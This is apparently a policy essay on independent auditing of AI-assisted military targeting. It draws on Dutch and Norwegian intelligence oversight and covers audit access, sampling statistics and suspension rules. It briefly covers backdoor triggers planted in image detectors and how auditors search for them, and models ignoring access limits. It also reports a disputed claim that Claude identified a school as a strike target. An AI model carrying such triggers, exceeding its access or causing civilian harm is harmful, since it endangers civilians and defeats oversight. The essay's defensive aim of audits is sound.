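The Netherlands divides oversight of its civilian and military intelligence services between two bodies. The Investigatory Powers Commission (TIB) reviews requests to use intrusive powers, such as hacking, before the services may use them. The Review Committee on the Intelligence and Security Services (CTIVD) checks whether the services follow the rules, both during and after the use of their powers. It does this partly by searching their systems itself.

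CTIVD's *Automated OSINT* (2022) examined tools that the Dutch intelligence services use to search open sources automatically. Its legal criteria included the reliability and accuracy of data.

In Norway, parliament elects the seven members of the EOS Committee, none of whom may be a sitting legislator. The committee has overseen the secret services, including military intelligence, since 1996. It can demand access to their archives, registers, premises and installations, and the services must comply with its decisions about what to inspect. Its staff includes technologists as well as lawyers. It cannot order a service to change its conduct, so it depends on criticism and on parliament's willingness to act. In 2016 it told parliament in a special report that it thought the legal basis for military intelligence's surveillance needed clarifying, and parliament passed a new intelligence law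 in 2020.

Both bodies differ from a select committee in the same way: they don't have to rely on a witness's description of the system.

### A Dutch inspection from start to finish

In June 2026 the CTIVD completed an inspection of how the two Dutch intelligence services handle bulk datasets. These datasets sometimes have millions of lines, and most of the people in them are of no interest to the services and never will be. Analysts use them, for example, to find the name behind a phone number. The same kind of link between a number and a name reportedly misled officers in Gaza when a militant had given his phone to someone else.

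CTIVD's *Toezichtrapport over verwerking van bulkdatasets door de AIVD en MIVD* (2026) describes how inspectors studied internal policies, lists of datasets and requests for permission in the services' systems, interviewed staff and sent written questions. They then selected datasets by risk and followed each one from when technicians loaded it until its deletion, checking at each stage whether the services had followed the law.

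They found serious faults in access. Some staff could open restricted datasets without permission or after their permission had ended, which was unlawful. The services had discovered and reported most of these cases themselves, which counts in their favor and also suggests that a duty to report helps inspectors.

The finding about logs is the most relevant to targeting. The logs could help trace a leak by showing who had searched which data. But they often could not show whether that person was entitled to search it at the time, because the rules changed and people moved between departments. They also didn't distinguish between looking data up and using it further. A targeting log with the same faults might record that an analyst had confirmed a launcher, but not which instructions applied at the time or whether the analyst had the authority to confirm it.

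The inspectors also found that nobody had central control of the datasets, that the services sometimes failed to recognize a collection as a bulk dataset, and that some compulsory reviews were late or had not happened. The military service had stored data without a valid end date. It deleted the data during the inspection, and the CTIVD could not determine which datasets were involved.

Other results were good. In a sample, the inspectors found none of the data that the law generally forbids, such as medical information. They saw no sign of improper algorithms in the cases they studied, and they could follow the services' reasoning about how sensitive each dataset was. The inspectors chose cases by risk, which is an efficient way to find faults, but only a random sample could show how common faults are across all the datasets.

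The CTIVD made 13 recommendations. Within three weeks, ministers accepted most of them in whole or in part, including better logs, in the Dutch government's *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 84 over verwerking van bulkdatasets* (2026). They also agreed to study automatic data lineage, which would trace each fact in an intelligence report back to its source. However, they warned about storage, computing capacity and security. In a target file, such a tool could show that an old report had been counted more than once.

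Ministers rejected one CTIVD recommendation outright, which was to set criteria for when to assess several datasets together, since combined datasets can reveal more about a person than any one alone. They replied that this could put even harmless datasets under heavy restrictions. That concern is reasonable for privacy, but in targeting, separate assessment would miss errors that arise only when one model's output feeds another.

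The CTIVD's power to compel is narrow. If the period for using a dataset obtained through special powers such as hacking is extended, the CTIVD can declare the extension unlawful and have the data destroyed, though the minister can appeal. It has not formally used this power since receiving it in July 2024, but one service withdrew its request after the CTIVD said it was considering doing so. The power doesn't cover datasets that the services bought or received from informants, even though the services classify those as sensitive more often.

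These arrangements may change, because the Netherlands is revising its intelligence law. *The intelligence services want more power* (2026), by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, reports that the services want weaker oversight. The group thinks the services' repeated violations are a reason to worry about giving them more freedom.

### What would work for targeting

The inspectors' basic method would work well for military targeting. Someone with clearance could select 50 targets in the military's own system and follow each from the first image to the damage report. At Minab, this might have revealed the analyst's note that never reached the target database, if the inspectors could search both the database and the system that held the note.

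Dutch law also gives inspectors deadlines they can check. A dataset obtained through general powers needs a review after at most 12, 24 or 36 months, depending on its sensitivity. A similar rule for target records would let an inspector count violations without judging any model. It might require a new image of every fixed site within 12 months and an earlier check before a planned strike.

Other features would need to change:

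| Dutch inspection | Problem for targeting |
|---|---|
| Asks mainly whether the services handled data lawfully | A lawful record can still name the wrong building |
| Took almost 21 months | Maven's developers worked in 90-day cycles |
| Left out sharing with foreign services | Allies supply much of the data for a joint operation |
| Examined the services' own systems | A supplier may hold the training data and test results |
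| Requires deletion of data kept too long | Investigators may need the data years after a strike |

The Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Kamerbrief inzake aanbieding rapport nr. 84 van de CTIVD* (2026) gives the dates for the second row. The CTIVD announced the inspection on September 24, 2024, and delivered its report on June 11, 2026. Maven could have gone through almost seven development cycles in that time. However, the wrong label at Minab lasted almost seven years, so several inspections of this length could each have caught it. This suggests that auditors can examine records and procedures slowly while testing models much more often.

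An outside body could not keep up with the pace of a war if it had to approve each targeting decision in advance. TIB assessed 4,615 requests in 2025. A targeting cell that reached the US Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour would make that many decisions in less than five hours.

Allied data is harder to inspect because an intelligence service usually needs its partner's consent before passing on what the partner supplied, and the partner could refuse to let inspectors see it. Under Norwegian law, the EOS Committee must take account of the need to protect information from abroad. The CTIVD has examined the subject separately, and in early 2026 its *All investigations* listed a current inquiry into the exchange of unevaluated data. For the Digital Targeting Web, the question of access to allied data can't wait for a later inspection. techUK's *Introducing the Digital Targeting Web Challenge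 Book* reports that the web's first test case concerns how Britain works within NATO's targeting process.

JSP 936 requires the responsible officer to be satisfied that foreign AI meets British policy before British forces use it, but the officer can judge this only with evidence from the ally or the company. British suppliers vary too, and the ministry's summary says its organizations urgently need more consistent contract terms.

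Oversight bodies elsewhere in Europe often don't know what the services have bought. In a survey for interface's *Data bought, rights ignored*, all but one of the delegations said nobody informs them of new contracts for commercial data, and none could block such a contract. Most had the authority to audit data-sharing with partners, but none had audited transfers of commercial data. If inspectors first hear of a supplier after the contract is signed, they have missed the best chance to secure access to its test results.

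### Secrecy and the burden on operations

Armed forces have good reasons to keep some audit findings secret. If an auditor revealed that a detector misses launchers under a particular kind of net, enemies would use that net. Each person who knows the detector's weaknesses could leak them or become a target for spies. An ally that doesn't trust the inspectors may also share less information.

Dutch practice addresses much of this. Inspectors work within the services' systems, and their public report describes methods in general terms. The 2026 report included every unlawful or careless practice they had found and had no secret version or annex. When the CTIVD does need to withhold something from the public, parliament can still see it. The government sent the classified version of an earlier report to the parliamentary committee on the secret services.

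A detector's blind spot is harder to publish than a fault in access permissions, though. Auditors could say publicly that a system failed its standard and whether the ministry had restricted its use, but tell only cleared legislators the conditions in which it fails. The public would have to trust the auditors about those details, which is a real drawback, but in Britain today it has to trust the ministry about nearly everything.

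The Dutch ministers gave a specific reason to take the objection about workload seriously. They wrote that scattered systems and safeguards, together with the administrative burden, make human error more likely. For example, an analyst who must fill in three more forms for each target will have less time to look at the image.

Much of that burden comes from making people do work that software could do. The Dutch services are building an application that automatically ends access to data when a permission expires, so nobody has to remember to withdraw it. Targeting software could likewise record the model version, the time and the analyst's actions automatically. Ministers caution that such changes to the logs will take time and staff, and that technical limits will determine how detailed the logs can be. This is a reason to specify the logs in the contracts for the Digital Targeting Web now,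 while developers are still building it.

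## How a routine audit could be designed

A routine audit of a targeting system has to find both old records, like the one at Minab, and faults in software that developers may revise every 90 days. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how outsiders could examine the companies that build the most capable AI models. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) proposes tamper-proof logs, incident reports and parliamentary briefings for military targeting in the European Union. Neither paper sets out a complete audit of a targeting system.

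The design below combines their ideas with the Dutch inspectors' methods. Any step without a named source is a synthesis based on the cases in Gaza, Iraq and Iran, and any thresholds in it are only illustrative.

### Who appoints the auditors and what they may demand

Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, thinks a reputable third party should ideally audit military AI, but expects secrecy to keep the work inside the armed forces. The Dutch and Norwegian inspectors are a reason to be less pessimistic, because they are outsiders with clearances who work in the secret services' own systems.

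A targeting inspectorate could follow their example. Parliament would elect its head for one fixed term and set its budget. The defense ministry would vet the staff but not choose them. A judge would hear appeals against refused clearances, so that the ministry could not exclude a critical auditor simply by calling that person a security risk. In the United States, GAO already has much of this independence and would mainly need more engineers and access to classified targeting systems.

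The team would need an image analyst, a machine-learning engineer, a statistician, a former targeting officer and a military lawyer. Brundage and colleagues want one lead auditor to take responsibility for the whole audit, even when specialists do parts of it. They would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and require a waiting period for people moving between companies and audit firms in either direction. These rules could exclude many of the few people who know a system like Maven well. In such cases, they suggest giving recent company employees a narrow technical task instead of the lead role.

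Auditors would be able to search the military's systems, interview staff without their commanders present and run the software themselves. If a company refused access without a good reason, auditors would treat the refusal as evidence against it, as Brundage and colleagues propose. They would therefore record any criterion they could not check as a result as "not met" instead of "not examined". The purchase contract has to give auditors this right of access.

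| Element | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Election by parliament; work inside secret systems | Norwegian and Dutch practice |
| Limits on shareholdings, waiting periods, one lead auditor | Brundage and colleagues |
| Tamper-proof logs and compulsory incident reports | Küsters and Conradie |
| A named officer accountable for each AI-assisted engagement | Rosen and Anderson-Samways |
| Findings that expire when the system changes | Brundage and colleagues; Richard and colleagues |
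| Data-age check, review without the AI output, numerical limits | Synthesis |

### What auditors can find with different access

An auditor who can only enter images and read the results will miss some faults. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. The last column of the table shows how each applies to the launcher detector.

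| Access | What the auditor gets | A fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Can enter inputs and see outputs | The detector marks milk tankers as launchers |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as probabilities | "Tanker" was nearly as likely as "launcher" |
| White-box | All internal values, and the ability to retrain the model | A hidden trigger planted by an enemy |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, internal test results | Nearly all the training pictures show deserts |

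Black-box tests miss some flaws, such as hidden triggers. Suppose the trigger is a square of four pixels, each in one of 16 colors, somewhere in an image of a million pixels. There are 65,536 color patterns and about a million positions, so trying them all would take about 65 billion versions of a single image. An auditor with white-box access can calculate which small changes move the score most and search in that direction. This is far more efficient, though it can still miss a well-hidden trigger.

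Black-box access also makes it hard to examine a system's parts separately. If Maven gives a wrong summary of a site, the auditor can't tell whether the image model mislabeled a vehicle or the language model misread a correct label.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit needs at least black-box access, because the results reflect how the system actually behaves, the same method works for any type of model, and such access creates fewer risks than deeper access. This is compatible with the view of Casper and colleagues, who object only to audits that stop at black-box access. Suppliers may prefer to stop there. When Google lobbied the European Union over its AI law in 2021, it claimed there would always be better methods than direct access to source code, such as checking inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

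Auditors of targeting systems should first get outside-the-box access and the ability to run the complete system. They would have found the fault at Minab in the target records, and the training images might have shown the Air Force that its missile detector had been trained on only one viewing angle. White-box access matters most where sabotage is a serious possibility.

Auditors can have deep access to a model without receiving a copy of it. Casper and colleagues suggest letting them run tests through a controlled connection or work in a secure room at the developer's site. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries visit nuclear facilities. The military or the company must not be able to watch the auditors' tests, or it could prepare for the next ones.

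### How much confidence an audit can give

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance so that readers know how far to rely on an audit. Their cost figures are rough estimates for auditing an AI company, and a classified military audit could cost more.

| Level | Time | Estimated cost | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
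| 2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Problems in parts not sampled; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At level 1, auditors test the model but largely believe what the company tells them about everything else. GAO's survey of Pentagon projects, which involved no software tests, would fall below this level. At level 2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat some of the developer's tests, compare written rules with what staff do, and check that the model they examined is the one in use.

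An auditor could make that last check on Maven by running 200 fixed inputs through both the test copy and the fielded system and comparing the results.

Level 2 is a sensible goal for a first targeting audit. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected it to become feasible by the middle of the year, but they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible. An audit would cost little compared with the software. Poland's reported contract for Maven comes to about $60 million a year, so a $1 million annual audit would add less than 2 percent.

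### Criteria that a system can fail

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability in every system. An auditor can't fail a system for lacking "reliability" until someone sets a limit on errors. Setting that limit is a political decision because it determines how much risk civilians will bear. Ministers should propose the limits and parliament should debate them, while auditors decide how to measure whether systems meet them.

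| Question | Possible limit |
|---|---|
| How often does the detector mark civilian vehicles as military? | At most 1 percent in every region |
| How old is the latest image of a fixed site on a strike list? | No more than 12 months |
| How many deliberately wrong targets do reviewers stop in an exercise? | At least 90 percent |
| How many past decisions can auditors reconstruct? | At least 99 percent |

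Auditors also need the freedom to look beyond these questions. Brundage and colleagues warn that an organization can meet its commitments in form but not in substance if the audit's scope is too narrow. Auditors who find that analysts copy target summaries from an unapproved chatbot should be able to examine that practice even though the audit plan doesn't cover it.

### One audit from start to finish

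Imagine a force that uses the launcher detector in two regions and has made 40,000 decisions with it in six months, approving 12,000 targets.

The auditors first list every system that affects a target. They compare the ministry's list with contracts, software licenses and network traffic, because staff may not think of a small tool as a targeting system. The ministry lists 12 systems, and the auditors use the network traffic to find a thirteenth, a language model that one headquarters uses to summarize target files.

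Next, the auditors check the age of the data. They search the records of 6,000 fixed sites and find 420 without an image from the past 12 months, including 35 on a strike list. They alert the force to those 35 before finishing their final report, since a strike could come first, and the force suspends strikes on them until someone has looked at new images. The auditors also compare a random sample of the up-to-date records with the images, because a recent date doesn't prove that anyone corrected the label.

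The auditors then test the detector on cases that its developers have never seen, measuring errors separately for each region. It wrongly marks 8 of 400 civilian vehicles in region A and 24 of 400 in region B. These error rates, 2 percent and 6 percent, both exceed the 1 percent limit, and region B's is three times region A's. The developers receive the error rates and a few examples, but not the full set of cases, because they could then correct the detector's answers on those pictures without fixing the underlying fault. The auditors replace part of the set each time.

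The auditors use a program to draw 300 approved targets and 100 rejected ones at random from the logs. The unit plays no part in the selection, so it can't submit only its best work. The rejected targets show which errors the analysts caught and whether they also rejected good detections.

Two analysts from another unit separately review each of these cases. They receive the images and reports that were available at the time, but not the software's label, its confidence score or the original decision. They disagree with the original approval, or are unsure, in 18 of the 300 approved cases. The auditors look for later evidence on those 18, such as new images or witness accounts. They find that six targets were wrong and three were right, and they can't settle the other nine. The error rate among the approved targets was between 2 percent (6 of 300) and 5 percent (15 of 300), if the analysts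 missed no errors in the other 282. To test that assumption, the auditors also look for later evidence on 50 of those 282 cases.

A target can be wrong even when the analyst acted reasonably on the available information, so the auditors record separately whether the target was wrong and whether the analyst was careless.

The auditors trace each of the six errors through its decision record. Three came from old records, two from the detector's mistakes in snow, and one from an analyst who changed a correct label. Marijan argues in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that decisions should be recorded throughout a system's life in a form that allows independent review.

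The logs must also be hard to alter. Küsters and Conradie would make tamper-proof targeting logs a minimum condition for lawful use. One method is to give each entry a digital fingerprint calculated from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone changes an old entry, every later fingerprint stops matching. The inspectorate keeps its own copy of the latest fingerprint each day so that it can detect whether someone has recalculated the whole chain.

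Such a log could have settled an early dispute about Minab by recording how the school entered the target list. Küsters and Conradie wrote in April that it appeared increasingly certain that Claude had identified the school as a target, whereas later reporting blamed an old database entry.

In their report, the auditors assign each fault an owner and a deadline, such as 30 days for the old records and 90 for the detector. When the deadline arrives, they repeat the failed test with new cases. A letter saying the unit has addressed the finding is not enough to close it.

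### How many cases it takes to rule out a rare error

If a system's true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A clean sample of 300 cases therefore rules out only error rates above about 1 percent, and ruling out rates above 0.1 percent takes 3,000 clean cases. If the auditors find errors, the numerator is larger than 3.

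| Errors found | 95 percent upper limit | Cases needed for a limit of 1% | Cases needed for a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630 | 6,300 |

Small differences in error rate matter in a large campaign. Across the 13,000 targets struck in Iran, an error rate of 1 percent would mean 130 wrong targets, and a rate of 0.1 percent would mean 13.

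A good system can also fail an audit that uses a small sample. Suppose a detector's true error rate is 0.2 percent, five times better than a limit of 1 percent. It has a 45 percent chance of making at least one error in 300 cases. If the auditors instead take 630 cases and allow up to two errors, this detector passes about 87 percent of the time, while one with a 1 percent error rate still passes only about 5 percent of the time. The auditors must choose the sample size and the number of permitted errors before they start. If they could keep adding cases until the result looked good, bad systems would pass much more often.

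These figures assume that the cases are independent and that reviewers notice every error. Three hundred video frames of one truck are closer to one case than to 300. If reviewers notice only 80 percent of errors, a clean sample of 300 rules out error rates above 1.25 percent, not 1 percent. Setting the same limit on the error rate in each region requires a full sample from each, so five regions would require 1,500 clean cases.

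Reviewing 3,000 cases at ten minutes each takes 500 hours, or 25 hours for each member of a team of 20. Finding 3,000 cases with reliable answers is probably harder. For very rare errors, the inspectorate will have to rely partly on reports of near misses and actual harm.

### What should trigger an extra audit

Brundage and colleagues recommend checking the faster-changing parts of a system more often. Auditors might examine staffing, training and chains of approval once or twice a year. Software would monitor the detector's daily output for sudden changes. An important event would trigger an additional audit between scheduled ones.

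A model update is the most frequent such event. A full audit of every update would be impractical, so the system would first rerun a fixed set of cases under the inspectorate's control. If the new version exceeded the error limit in any region, or made many mistakes the old version had not made, the force would keep using the old version until auditors had examined the new one. Changing the detector's confidence threshold should also count as an update.

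Auditors would have to collect new test cases before the force used the system routinely in a new theater. In an emergency, the force could start using it with extra human review while auditors collected those cases.

Serious civilian harm, a group of near misses with the same apparent cause, or a sharp rise in how often officers override warnings about old data would also start an audit. The program's managers shouldn't decide whether an event qualifies, because they have an interest in calling it minor. Brundage and colleagues admit there is no agreement yet on how large a change in an AI system should require a new review, so the first thresholds would need revision with experience.

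Küsters and Conradie propose compulsory incident reports, modeled on European aviation safety rules, to reveal such events. A body with security clearance would collect the reports in an anonymized database open to parliamentary oversight bodies, and researchers would get a redacted version. The proposed reporting duty covers errors attributable at least partly to an AI output, so it would need to be extended to cover errors in the data.

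### Three versions of one finding

Brundage and colleagues would give the full audit report to company leaders and, in some cases, regulators, and give outsiders a summary or redacted version. A targeting audit needs a third version for parliament. The table shows how each version could present the detector's failure in region B.

| | Classified report | Parliamentary version | Public summary |
|---|---|---|---|
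| Readers | Ministry, unit and inspectorate | Legislators with clearance | Everyone |
| Result | 6 percent wrong in B, by season and sensor | 6 percent wrong in one region | The detector failed its civilian-risk limit |
| Cause | Missing snow images; the exact conditions of failure | Poor training data for that region | Poor training data |
| Known wrong targets | Every case, with its records | Number and consequences | Number, unless it would expose an operation |
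| Remedy | Technical changes and deadline | Deadline and restrictions on use | Whether the ministry met the deadline |

Each finding would have the same number in all three versions, so legislators could check that none was missing from the public one. The inspectorate would write every version. The ministry could correct factual errors and ask the inspectorate to remove specific secrets, but it could not change a conclusion. If the two disagreed about removing a secret, the parliamentary committee would hear both sides and decide.

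Every version should also state what access the auditors had and what they could not examine, because a finding of no serious faults means little if the auditors never saw the target records.

Küsters and Conradie suggest giving a European Parliament subcommittee technical staff and classified briefings, partly on the model of the German parliament's intelligence oversight panel. They also suggest publishing annual assessments. The briefings would depend on voluntary agreements with national defense ministries, so a ministry that wanted to hide problems could decline. A national parliament has more leverage because it controls the defense budget.

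### When to suspend a system

The political analyst Brian Hudson wants Congress to adopt a "civilian stop rule" for AI-assisted targeting. Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would trigger a temporary suspension of the system in comparable missions, an independent review and a public explanation of the system's role. The rule resembles the "error budget" that software companies sometimes set for a service. If the service fails more often than the budget allows, they stop releasing new versions until they have found and fixed the cause. Human Rights Watch goes further than Hudson and calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until safeguards are in place.

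Under an automatic rule, the people who want to keep using the system don't decide whether to stop it. The rule would also give the ministry a reason to investigate quickly. After Minab, Maven stayed in use while the Pentagon withheld its inquiry.

The main argument against switching off a targeting system after evidence of civilian harm is that commanders may need it to find launchers about to fire on their troops or on a city. An enemy could also fake such evidence to get the system switched off. Units might report less harm if any report could lose them a tool they depend on.

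The effect on civilians of suspending the software depends on what the force does instead. Suppose a unit approves 1,000 targets a month with the software, of which 10 are wrong. Without it, the unit has time to approve only 400, of which 8 are wrong. Suspension then prevents two wrong strikes a month, but also 598 correct ones. If headquarters still requires 1,000 targets and the manual error rate stays at 2 percent, the number of wrong targets doubles to 20.

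A narrower rule would preserve most of the benefit. After grave harm, every comparable target would immediately need a second review by someone who hasn't seen the AI output, which would slow the system without switching it off. The auditors would have 14 days to identify the likely source of the error and suspend only the part responsible. After Minab, for example, that would have meant putting all fixed targets with old records on hold. If the auditors couldn't find the cause in time, the whole function would stop for comparable planned strikes.

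A senior commander could continue using a suspended function to defend against an imminent attack, but would have to sign a written reason and inform the parliamentary committee within 72 hours. The public summary would include the number of these exceptions. The reported overrides before the Minab strike suggest that such exceptions can become routine.

The inspectorate should have the power to suspend planned use, because a ministry under pressure to win a war will rarely suspend its own system. The inspectorate may not need to use this power often, since the threat alone led one Dutch service to withdraw a request.

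### How an audit can make matters worse

Auditors can become too close to the people they examine. Brundage and colleagues note that in other industries, letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems, even when payment didn't depend on the result. An auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to soften bad news. Public inspectors face similar pressure because they depend on the ministry for daily cooperation and perhaps for their next job.

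Fixed terms and waiting periods help, but auditors also need oversight. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the United States created a board to oversee the auditors of listed companies, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. Before an audit of a targeting system, a separate team could plant 20 known faults in the material. If the auditors found only 12, they would have to report that, and readers would know that the audit had probably missed other faults too.

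Box-ticking is harder to prevent because even a well-meant rule can become a formality. Küsters and Conradie propose a minimum review period before anyone can act on an AI recommendation. If the minimum were 60 seconds, a tired analyst could confirm the label after four and wait out the rest, and the log would still show full compliance. An auditor should therefore also check whether analysts open more images during the review period and whether they catch more of the wrong targets planted in exercises.

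A favorable audit can also make analysts careless. Suppose a target list contains 50 errors and analysts catch 60 percent of them, leaving 20. If they trust the system more after it passes an audit and catch only 40 percent, 30 errors remain, ten more than before, even though the software hasn't changed.

An audit result on a user's screen should give the model version, region, date and measured error rate, never just a "certified" mark. Brundage and colleagues propose that a finding lapse automatically when the conditions behind it no longer hold. If the force installs a new detector or moves to another region, the old result should disappear from the screen.

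### The auditors promised under the White House accord

Six American AI companies have agreed to hire external auditors. On September 29, 2026, the heads of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's new term for AI). On December 3, Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported the first deadlines. Each company agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. They also agreed to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee by then.

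The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). There is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so each company can choose its own auditor, which is the arrangement Brundage and colleagues warn about. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly drafted the accord (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’*). If so, one of the companies under audit helped decide what the auditors would examine, though that doesn't make the terms bad.

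These auditors assess whether a company's controls work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* explains that the controls cover a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should prevent models from entering other computer systems in unintended ways. Such an audit would be useful for targeting if, for example, it found that a model used inside Maven sometimes ignored limits on what it could access, but it would not cover most of what can go wrong with a target.

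| Part of a targeting system | Would a company auditor have to examine it? |
|---|---|
| Safety controls on a signatory's AI model | Yes |
| That model's mistakes about targets | No |
| Image detectors from companies outside the accord | No |
| Palantir's platform and its AI checker | No |
| The military's target records | No |
| Analysts' reviews and the resulting strikes | No |

Several military suppliers also did not sign the accord. Executives from Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House event without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. In May, Manson's *Tech giants Microsoft, Amazon hand Pentagon more control over AI systems* named eight companies that had agreed to let the Pentagon use their AI tools for lawful operations, potentially including targeting. Of these, SpaceX, OpenAI, Google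 and Nvidia later signed the accord, but Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Reflection AI did not.

Even at the companies that signed, an auditor without clearance could not see how the Pentagon uses a model on a classified network, and the company itself may not know. A military inspectorate could still use the company auditor's work as a starting point, especially for training methods and internal tests that the Pentagon can't see. For that, the Pentagon's contracts would have to require suppliers to hand over the full audit report for every model version they deliver.
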